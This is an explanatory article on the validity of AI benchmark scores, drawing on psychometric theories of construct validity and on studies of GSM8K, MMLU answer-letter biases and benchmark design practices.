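# Do AI benchmark scores measure the abilities they name?

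## What is a benchmark score meant to tell its reader?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new system, researchers use them to see whether a training method worked, and companies and governments consult them before they buy or regulate. A benchmark is usually named after an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension, but the score is only a tally of tasks done correctly. Readers have to infer the ability from the tally, and designers of school exams and psychological tests were debating how to justify that inference decades before anyone tested a language model.

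A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To write an answer, it picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts large quantities of text well. Its abilities develop through this process instead of being programmed one by one. Because training doesn't produce a list of those abilities, anyone who wants to know what a model can do has to test it on tasks and count how many it gets right.

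### The ability, the task and the metric

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, is a good first example because it is simple and very widely used. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced it at the AI company OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 problems, or items, written by people, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one item, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets (six). Developers may train a model on 7,473 of the problems and must test it on the other 1,319 (*LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, 2024). A score of 80% therefore means that the model gave the right final number for about 1,055 of the 1,319 test problems.

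In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and divided each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems from grade-school maths, and the metric is exact match, which means the model gets the point if its final answer matches the answer key. Testing specialists call the phenomenon a construct, meaning an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly.

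Distinguishing ability, task and metric shows where a score can fail to measure the ability it names. First, the task can require more than one ability. Cobbe and colleagues say the main difficulty of their problems lies in both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps, so a wrong answer might come from poor reading or poor reasoning. It might also come from an arithmetic slip, and they gave their models a calculator to reduce these. Second, the metric checks only the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning.

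The opposite error also happens, as in one of the three sample problems printed in their paper. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda, 36 in all, for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That makes 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to get 25 and gives the answer as 11, so a model that reasoned correctly would lose the point. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain errors that break them. Errors at that rate matter little when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but they matter more when both models score near the top.

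Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They are less comfortable when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", a much wider ability than the questions sample.

### How models answer and how graders mark

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark. Bean and colleagues found it in 40.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and it was the only format in 18.5%. One common way to get a model's answer is to let it write freely and have software extract the chosen letter from the reply. Another is cloze prompting, in which the prompt gives the question and the lettered options, then stops where the answer letter should come. The evaluator checks which of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability of coming next. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

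Exact match also works for questions without answer options, such as those in GSM8K, if the answer is a number or a few words. It is by far the most common metric. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks used it at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else.

Longer answers are harder to grade because a summary or a piece of medical advice can be right in many different wordings, and a program that only compares text cannot recognise them all. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two passages mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system the evaluator is testing. Many evaluators still give a second model a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each mark, and let it grade; 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks used such a judge, while 13.0% used human raters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science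 joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check the judge's marks against human marks on a representative sample.

The last common format tests agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the agent edits the code, and the grader runs automatic tests and awards the point if the program passes. No one has to compare wordings, and the task looks much more like real work than a quiz question does, but success depends only on what the tests happen to check.

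These formats trade convenience against realism. Bean and colleagues note that multiple choice rarely resembles real use, while free text is more realistic but costs more to mark. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks. The International Network warns that once evaluators decide to automate the marking, they tend to choose abilities that a machine can score easily, and can end up measuring a convenient stand-in instead of the ability they cared about. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

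### A readable number, in a context, for an ability

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) write in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* that a benchmark should provide "human-interpretable measures of context specific abilities". The wording is their own, but they credit the idea to Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, a survey of benchmarks for language understanding that requires knowledge of the world as well as of words. The phrase sets three requirements, and a score can meet one and fail another.

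Benchmarks were originally attractive because they gave people a number they could read. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Storks and colleagues list the objections that later researchers raised: the test rewards deception, it is impractical in several ways, and it gives no feedback on a continuous scale. The last objection was the main argument for benchmarks. If a developer improves a system from dreadful to poor, both versions fail Turing's test, so the test doesn't show the improvement. On a benchmark, the same change might raise the score from 30% to 38%. Storks and colleagues therefore want metrics that are objective, easy to calculate, and fine-grained enough to show small improvements and compare approaches.

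Interpreting a percentage still requires reference points. One is the score of a trivial method, such as guessing at random or always giving the most common answer. Storks and colleagues mention a two-way task in which the most common answer is right 67% of the time, so a score of 70% there means little, while 70% on a balanced four-option test is far above chance. The usual second reference point is a human score, which can also mislead. On SQuAD 1.1, where the reader answers by marking a stretch of a passage, people scored 77.0%, losing points mostly because they left unnecessary words out of the stretch they marked. Machines later scored far higher, and Storks and colleagues suspect that the low human figure owed more to the marking than to any real difficulty. On RACE, another reading benchmark, crowd workers scored 73.5% and experts 94.5%, so "human level" could refer to either score.

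People also read scores as points on a trend, which can mislead them. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues plotted GSM8K scores against model size and, in what they called a naive extrapolation, estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to reach 80%. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported a score above 80% using small models. One had 1.3 billion parameters, roughly an eight-millionth of the extrapolated size. Training it on a large set of artificial problems in the style of GSM8K raised its score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a second model to pick the best of several candidate solutions raised the score above 80%. Model size was only one of the things that affected the score, and a reader could not tell from the score alone whether a model was better at reasoning in general or had practised this kind of problem intensively.

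Context, the second requirement, covers both the material on the test and the conditions of the attempt. GSM8K samples short English word problems that need nothing beyond early algebra, so a score on it is most direct evidence of how well a model solves problems like those. The conditions can matter as much as the material. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to write out its working before the answer, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer straight away. Letting a model produce 100 solutions and submit the one that a trained checker ranked highest helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A model therefore has no single GSM8K score. Moore and colleagues advise users to read a benchmark result within the context of its task, not as a definitive measure of general capability.

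Storks and colleagues are most cautious about the third requirement, that the number measure an ability. When a system beats people on a benchmark, they write, this "seems to suggest" that it has acquired the skills and knowledge the benchmark requires. They hedge partly because researchers usually cannot explain how a neural network reached its answers, and so cannot confirm that it used the skill. Many popular datasets also contain accidental patterns that let a system score well even without the skill. Models could answer up to 48% of one set of questions about pictures without seeing the picture. Both problems arise because a benchmark records answers, while a claim about ability is partly a claim about how the system reached them.

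### What reading tests had already shown

Tests of people have the same problem. Zawoyski (2017) points out in *Examining Eye Movements of Elementary Students During Reading Comprehension Assessment* that an accuracy score on a reading test stands in for comprehension. The score doesn't show what the student did before choosing an answer. Students sometimes use response strategies, which are ways of answering that change the score without using the ability being tested. Moore and colleagues worry that such strategies skew benchmark scores too, and they cite a 1996 experiment by Luis Cordón and Jeanne Day on standardized reading tests.

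Cordón and Day randomly split high-school students into two groups. One group took part of a standardized reading test, with several questions on each passage. The other group read the same passages, was told that the exercise was not a test, and answered a single multiple-choice question about the main idea of each. Some students in each group thought aloud as they worked so the researchers could follow what they were doing. Both groups used strategies, but the students taking the test used significantly more, and the groups differed particularly in how they reread the text. Thinking aloud made students significantly worse at identifying main ideas.

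The experiment shows that people handle a passage differently when they face a standard test, though the groups differed both in the number of questions and in what they believed the exercise was, so the word "test" may not explain the whole difference. The experiment is weaker evidence of how many points the extra strategies added. Later research suggests that some popular strategies do not help at all. The University of Georgia's *How test-taking strategies affect students' reading comprehension* (2024) describes an eye-tracking study of third, fifth and eighth graders, in which those who read the whole passage before the questions tended to be more accurate and to finish sooner. That may be because stronger readers are more likely to read that way. Zawoyski's own experiment avoids this problem by having the same 84 children use both orders, and starting with the questions was generally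 less efficient there too.

The format of the questions also shapes what students think they are doing. Liao (2021), in *Exploring Task-completion Processes in L2 Reading Assessments*, reviews studies in which learners of English treated multiple-choice reading tests as puzzles to solve, even without a time limit, and often worked by eliminating options. Researchers have called skill at this "test-wiseness" since 1965. But Liao also cites a study in which the answer options deepened readers' understanding of the passage by giving them new information to combine with it.

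Moore and colleagues ask the same question about language models. A model that tends to choose answer A whenever it is uncertain is using a very crude response strategy, and its score reflects both that habit and what it knows. The researchers grant that falling back on a default under uncertainty is an important part of intelligence, but their example, MMLU, is a multiple-choice benchmark meant to measure knowledge and language understanding, not this habit.

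## What makes a score valid evidence of an ability?

Suppose an AI system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for exceptional school-age mathematicians. Someone might conclude that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, or that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) considers both conclusions.

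Salaudeen and colleagues call accuracy on the textbook questions a criterion, meaning something an evaluator can measure directly, in this case by giving the system the questions and counting the correct answers. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, which can't be checked this way because there is no set of questions that everyone accepts as mathematical reasoning itself. They argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate-level techniques, so it is a fairly short step from an Olympiad score to a claim about textbook algebra. Human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and an Olympiad score is very weak evidence about those.

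An Olympiad score that fails as a measure of reasoning can still support a narrower claim, which Salaudeen and colleagues think critics of benchmarks often overlook. The distinction also has legal consequences. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the higher class have more obligations. Risk is a construct, and if the chosen benchmarks don't track it, the classification could falsely reassure regulators.

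Construct validity is the extent to which a score supports claims about the trait or ability the test is named for. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what it is and how to establish it.

### A network of expected relations

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Its main new idea was construct validity, which two members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

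Older methods were good enough for many tests. An employer who has applicants arrange blocks only needs to know whether the scores predict good work. But a psychologist measuring anxiety has nothing so definite to compare the scores with, because every other measure of anxiety is also open to doubt.

Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to look at many relations at once. In their example, scores on a "test X" correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.) Test X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class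 or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does, and the very low correlations are as important to that conclusion as the higher ones.

Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relations a nomological network, meaning a network of laws. It connects constructs to each other and to things people can observe, and at least some of the connections must yield checkable predictions. On their view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. They compare this with temperature. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others. The height of a mercury column followed that feeling, observers agreed more about the column than about the feeling, and the readings fitted regular laws about melting points and gas pressure. Eventually scientists trusted the thermometer over the hand. A test can likewise become more trustworthy than the rough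 judgements its designers first checked it against.

Validity in this sense comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl show how to set limits on it. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% (.40²) of the consistent variation in the creativity scores comes from something other than creativity. If the creativity test also correlates at .60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, then 36% (.60²) is a tentative lower limit on the share that comes from creativity. That share would be between 36% and 84%, a wide range that further studies would have to narrow.

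A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers can also disagree about the network of theoretical relationships that defines the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades one that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the other that it does not. Researchers can disagree about "reasoning" in the same way, since some use it to mean reaching correct conclusions and others use it to mean reaching them by sound steps.

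Most psychologists have not done this work. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the term "construct validity" is widely used, but few researchers use networks to quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. AI researchers who adopt the method will find that psychologists have developed its theory further than its practice.

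### The inference or the ability

By 1995 a broader view of validity had become influential, largely through Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick argues that validity belongs to how people interpret and act on a score, not to the test itself. Suppose a chemistry exam is written in dense prose. Its scores would be invalidly low for poor readers if a college took them as a measure of chemistry knowledge, but they might still work well for predicting success in a course that demands both chemistry and heavy reading. Messick was extending an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, who had written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences".

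His more controversial step was to bring the social consequences of testing into validity. In his view, harm counts against a test's validity only when it comes from a flaw in the measurement, for instance when applicants are turned down for a job because the test left out something they were good at.

Michael Kane made the approach more practical by asking test users to write out the whole argument from answers to decision, then support each assumption in it. Messick describes one of Kane's examples, a placement test that sends students to either remedial algebra or calculus, for which Kane examined seven assumptions. Messick thinks these leave a gap, because a single total lets a student's strength in some algebra skills hide a serious weakness in others, and none of the seven assumptions covered that. So the method helps test users find weak assumptions only if they think to write them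 down. Total scores on AI benchmarks can also hide specific weaknesses, because two models can both score 80% while failing on quite different questions.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this as needlessly complicated. They hold that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test, whether or not anyone has evidence of it. Correlations can suggest the causal link but can't replace it. Borsboom points out that height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, yet nobody measures height by weighing people. The paper therefore recommends that researchers study how the attribute produces the answers, and spend less effort on how it relates to other attributes.

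Suppose that scores on a "reasoning" benchmark relate to other tests exactly as theory predicts, but that the models reach their answers by recalling similar problems. Borsboom and colleagues would have to call the benchmark invalid for reasoning from the start. For Cronbach and Meehl, the evidence would support its validity until a prediction failed, perhaps on problems unlike any the models were trained on. Messick and Kane would ask what the user wanted to conclude from the scores. They might accept the inference that a model will do well on more questions like these, but they would reject the inference that it reasons.

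### What each account would demand of a "reasoning" benchmark

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the three accounts as foundations for testing language models and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's.

To satisfy the causal account, researchers would have to find something inside models that qualifies as reasoning and show that differences in it produce the differences in scores. The obvious method is interpretability research, which traces the computations inside a model. So far, Freiesleben writes, that work has mainly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about the location of Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. Freiesleben still thinks it would be too restrictive to rule out talk of measuring a model's reasoning for now, because words like "reasoning" help people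 describe and predict what models do. This is a good argument for using the word, but the word can be a useful label for a pattern of scores even when nobody has evidence of what produces the pattern.

On Messick and Kane's inferential account, a developer starts from the intended conclusion. If the conclusion is that a model can be trusted to check contracts, the developer has to show that the questions cover the reasoning contracts require, that the marking is sound, that success carries over to real contracts, and that the remaining errors are tolerable. Freiesleben objects that this procedure gives little help in defining reasoning. The objection is strongest when the claim is about reasoning itself. A law firm that cares only about contracts can test the model on contracts without a theory of reasoning. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to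 support them, so the two approaches can be combined.

A designer who follows the network account would draw the network before writing any questions. Freiesleben illustrates this with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The tasks under reasoning include continuing a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, solving logical syllogisms, and planning a multi-step search. The designer builds a benchmark for each task and checks it against an independently built benchmark for the same task. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. The designer then checks across many models whether reasoning scores rise with working-memory scores, as the theory predicts for people, and whether they are unrelated to emotional-intelligence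 scores.

Giving the same subjects many different tests is demanding, but it is easier with AI models than with people. An evaluator can run one model on as many benchmarks as the budget allows, while psychologists struggle to get the same volunteers to take dozens of tests.

The weak point is the reliance on a theory of human abilities. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, a combination the theory doesn't predict. Either the benchmarks are faulty or machine abilities are organised differently from human ones. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers have only begun to validate them carefully, but allows that the network for models may end up looking different. However, people understand "reasoning" as they would if the word described a person, and Freiesleben starts from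 a human theory partly to keep the technical meaning close to the ordinary one. The more researchers adapt the network to fit models, the less readers can rely on the ordinary meaning.

### Two basic failures

Messick describes two ways scores go wrong, and evaluators can use his description whichever account of validity they prefer. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct (what the test is meant to measure) causes consistent differences in scores. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Messick holds that both affect every assessment, so the practical problem is how much of each a test has.

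Irrelevant variance can lower or raise scores. It lowered them in the chemistry exam above, where poor readers lost marks for their reading. Answer formats can do the same to language models. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed ask for structured output such as JSON, a strict notation for data, which can be difficult for a model to produce. A model that works out the right answer but misplaces a bracket may lose the point. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can tell formatting mistakes from wrong answers.

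Scores rise for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested when a question's wording gives away the answer, or when a test-taker already knows the material, like a student who has read the comprehension passage before. Response habits can raise or lower scores. Cronbach and Meehl mention a data-interpretation test that was meant to measure reasoning skills, but an analysis showed that scores also depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", regardless of the question. A model that defaults to answer A when it is uncertain has a similar habit.

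Practice is harder to classify. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a rule from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and improves their schoolwork, the test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores improve, its validity is poor. By the same rule, the higher scores of the small models that practised on imitation GSM8K problems would reflect a gain in mathematical ability only to the extent that the models also improved at other mathematics.

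Underrepresentation is easier to overlook, because nothing in the test looks wrong. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark made from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Even if a model answered every question correctly, the evaluator would not know how well it handles larger numbers. The benchmark would therefore be poor evidence of ability in mathematics as engineers use it, though it would be adequate for a claim about AIME questions.

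People can disagree about which skills are irrelevant to a test. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but that American mathematics teachers had adopted a broader goal, "mathematical power", which includes it. Similarly, reading is irrelevant if GSM8K is meant to measure pure reasoning, but essential if it is meant to measure solving word problems. Removing a skill that seems irrelevant can also remove part of the ability being tested. If a designer presented every GSM8K problem as an equation, the test would no longer require reading, but it would also no longer require turning a situation into mathematics, which many people would count as reasoning.

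### The objection to "general" benchmarks

Benchmarks with very broad names are the most prone to these problems. In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure a general ability such as language or visual understanding. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

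One of their two main cases is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a set of English-language tasks that was a standard measure of progress for some years. Its creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing, awkward file formats and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues object that the collection doesn't map the skills that understanding requires. It neglects pragmatics, the way context changes what a speaker means, and it doesn't test negation properly. It also mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, so a low score could reflect a lack of either. GLUE therefore has both of the failures Messick describes, because it leaves out part of the ability it names and its scores also depend on something else.

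Their other case is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to measure object recognition. Its creators wanted to cover the whole world of objects, but despite its size, the sample was not representative. An analysis of where the pictures came from traced 45% to the United States and only about 1% to China.

Companies have made even broader claims based on such results. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

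Raji and colleagues object that every dataset is finite and made from a particular point of view, and that benchmark tasks are selected arbitrarily. The second objection is much stronger. Every school exam is also finite and made from a particular point of view, and testing specialists don't regard that as fatal, because a finite sample can represent a large domain if someone has defined the domain and sampled it carefully. But nobody can draw a fair sample of "language understanding" without first saying what it includes, and GLUE's tasks were not chosen on the basis of any such definition.

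A network of the kind Freiesleben proposes would, in principle, supply one. Raji and colleagues are sceptical of attempts to repair broad benchmarks and say that adding more tasks won't fix them. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, where they consider them valuable, and investigate broad abilities by other means. These include systematically designed sets of test cases, close analysis of errors, and experiments that remove one component of a system at a time to see what it contributes.

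### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers address these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those for relevance and reduced them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered a standard set of questions about each.

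Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers and did not always agree. Their average agreement was .524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Whether a definition is "contested" is evidently partly a matter of opinion, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

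Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition can still be useful because it tells readers which meaning the designers had in mind. Bean and colleagues suggest that designers also state what does not count, for instance that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

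Very few of the papers were free of weaknesses. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, but the standard was lenient. Designers could meet it by noting that their tasks came from real work or by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer offered more specific evidence by comparing their benchmark with others for similar phenomena (35.2%), with human performance (32.4%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). In 12.3% of cases, the designers took all their questions from whatever data was easiest to get.

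The review measures what designers wrote down, which is an imperfect guide to the quality of their benchmarks. A careful designer may have left the reasoning out of the paper, and a confident paragraph about validity may be wrong. The sample includes only conference papers up to 2024, so it misses newer work and the tests that AI laboratories release without formal peer review. The review therefore can't show whether the laboratories' tests are better or worse than the academic ones.

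Bean and colleagues drew up a checklist with eight headings from their findings. Designers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination (test questions getting into a model's training data), use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors that models make, and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid. The researchers don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask designers to publish the completed checklist and explain any omissions.

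They apply the checklist to GSM8K, which does well under several headings. Its creators describe both the task and the ability it is meant to measure. They had writers compose the problems from scratch, using varied starting prompts to keep the questions diverse, and had people check the results. They also reported repeated runs and how much the scores varied.

GSM8K has gaps under other headings. Its creators gave their own models a calculator, but the calculator is not part of the benchmark, and another team may test without one. Bean and colleagues would treat every model alike by letting models submit a mathematical expression for the grading software to work out. They would also add reworded versions of the questions, because small changes in phrasing can affect a model's answers. GSM8K has no secret reserve of questions and no canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers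 find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores, partly because models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind. The original paper includes no analysis of errors, although later researchers sorted the mistakes into types and used the results to improve their models.

The largest gap is that the GSM8K paper says little about how solving its maths problems relates to logical reasoning more broadly, though it explains how the collection improves on earlier ones in quality and size. The paper names reading comprehension as part of the difficulty, so Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much it contributes, for example by labelling each problem with how much reading and how much reasoning it requires. An evaluator could then check whether a model's mistakes cluster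 in problems that are hard to read or hard to reason through.

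## Can a model's guessing habits change its score?

If each letter is correct equally often on a four-option test, a model that always answers A scores about 25%, the same as one that guesses at random. A habit of choosing A changes the score only if the answer key is uneven or if the habit replaces answers that would have been right more often than chance.

MMLU, the benchmark that Moore and colleagues studied, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, and its correct answers are spread slightly unevenly across the answer letters. On average across the subjects, the right answer is A for 23.1% of questions and D for 27.0%. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered A almost every time and scored 23.1%, the same as the average share of A answers. If it had answered D every time, it would have scored about 27.0% without knowing anything more.

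### How strongly a letter pulls

Moore and colleagues started with cloze prompting. Their prompt ends with "the best answer choice is (", and the model's answer is

the letter *a* with the highest P(*a* | *Q*, *C*),

where *Q* is the question and *C* is the set of labelled options. The weakness of this method is that the probability of a letter depends partly on the letter itself. A model may find A likelier than D at that point in the prompt whatever the question is. The probability a label has before the model sees any question is its base rate, and the pull it exerts on the model's answers is the base-rate effect.

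To measure base rates, Moore and colleagues deleted the question and replaced the text of every option with the word "choice". The options then differed only in letter and position. They ran this prompt with the labels in all 24 possible orders and averaged each letter's probability, so that a preference for the first position would not look like a preference for A. They avoided an empty prompt because "A" is also an English article and often starts a sentence.

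They tested four hypotheses on five models. The first was that base rates differ between letters. This held for every model, and A's base rate was well above the others. The second was that these differences influence answers under cloze prompting. To check this, they grouped the questions by correct letter and calculated accuracy for each group. GPT-2 was almost always right when the answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise. Mistral and SOLAR, two open models of 7 and 10.7 billion parameters, had the same imbalance, but it was much weaker. In all three, accuracy by letter correlated almost perfectly with the letters' base rates.

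These correlations are weaker evidence than they sound, because each rests on only four points, one per letter. If a model has both its highest base rate and by far its highest accuracy at A, the correlation will be close to 1 almost regardless of the other three letters. The two Llama models also had a higher base rate for A, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between letters. A base rate therefore shows which letter a model might choose more often when it is unsure, but the evaluator still has to check whether it does.

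### Asking about one option at a time

The third hypothesis was that a different way of asking would reduce the problem. In counterfactual prompting, the evaluator puts each letter into the prompt in turn ("answer choice A is the", "answer choice B is the" and so on) and measures the probability that the next word is "best". The model's answer is

the letter *a* with the highest P("best" | *Q*, *C*, *a*).

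All four options are now compared by the probability of the same word, so the base rates of A, B, C and D as next words no longer matter.

Counterfactual prompting weakened the correlation between base rates and accuracy in every model except Llama 3, but clear letter preferences remained. Moore and colleagues write in their abstract that the method sufficiently mitigates the effect, but in their results they reject that hypothesis. They argue that the letter still influences the model because it appears in the prompt. After "answer choice D is the", for instance, a model might find "last" more likely and "best" less likely than after "answer choice A is the", whatever the question. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit every model equally well. Mistral's accuracy no longer correlated with base rates at all, yet it still chose A far too often, so something other than the measured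 base rates caused its preference.

Counterfactual prompting also lowered the scores of the better models. On the same MMLU questions, Llama 3's score fell from 0.574 to 0.341 and SOLAR's fell from 0.564 to 0.366. An evaluator who used this method to remove a model's habit of favoring certain answer letters would have lost much of the evidence that the models knew anything.

### Taking a letter out of the answer key

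For their fourth hypothesis, Moore and colleagues changed the benchmark instead of the prompt. Their new benchmark, Nvr-X-MMLU ("never X"), consists of four versions of MMLU. In Nvr-A, they shuffled each question's options until the correct one was at B, C or D, so that A is never right. Nvr-B, Nvr-C and Nvr-D do the same for the other letters. A model's final score is its lowest accuracy across the four versions.

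The score of a model that knows nothing depends on how it guesses. If it guesses uniformly, it has a one-in-four chance on every question in every version and scores 25%. If it always answers A, it gets a third of the questions right on Nvr-B, Nvr-C and Nvr-D, where A is one of three possible places for the answer, but none on Nvr-A, so it scores 0%. If it never answers A and guesses equally among B, C and D, it gets a third right on Nvr-A. On Nvr-B, the answer is at A a third of the time, and the model always misses it. The rest of the time the answer is at C or D, and the model has a one-in-three chance. It therefore gets 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of the questions right, or about 22%, and the result is the same on Nvr-C and Nvr-D. All three strategies would score 25% on the ordinary test if its correct answers were spread evenly across the four positions.

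The real models had these accuracies under cloze prompting:

| Model | MMLU | Nvr-A | Nvr-B | Nvr-C | Nvr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.231 | 0.007 | 0.336 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| Llama 2 | 0.348 | 0.314 | 0.398 | 0.346 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3 | 0.574 | 0.560 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.629 |
| Mistral | 0.393 | 0.273 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.512 |
| SOLAR | 0.564 | 0.503 | 0.625 | 0.608 | 0.594 |

Every model scored lowest on Nvr-A. GPT-2's results were almost exactly those of the imaginary model that always answers A, while Llama 3's score fell only slightly. Llama 3 was the only one of the five models to score above 25% on Nvr-X-MMLU with counterfactual prompting.

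### Habit and luck

Mistral's results allow an estimate of how much of its score comes from guessing. Suppose that a model can answer a fraction *k* of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses blindly on the rest. On a four-option test with correct answers spread evenly across the options, it should score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Setting this equal to Mistral's score of 0.393 gives *k* = 0.191, so about half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

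Exam designers have long used an equivalent formula, the correction for guessing, which subtracts a fraction of the wrong answers from the right ones. With four options the fraction is one third, because blind guessing produces three wrong answers for each right one. Mistral's corrected score is 0.393 − 0.607/3, which is again 0.191.

Mistral would score 0.191 on Nvr-A if it answered A whenever it guessed, because none of its guesses would be right, and 0.393 if it guessed uniformly. It scored 0.273, which under the know-or-guess model means that about 70% of its guesses were A. The know-or-guess model also predicts an average of 0.393 across the four versions, but Mistral averaged about 0.42. MMLU's slight shortage of A answers explains at most half of that difference, so reshuffling the options must have changed something else too.

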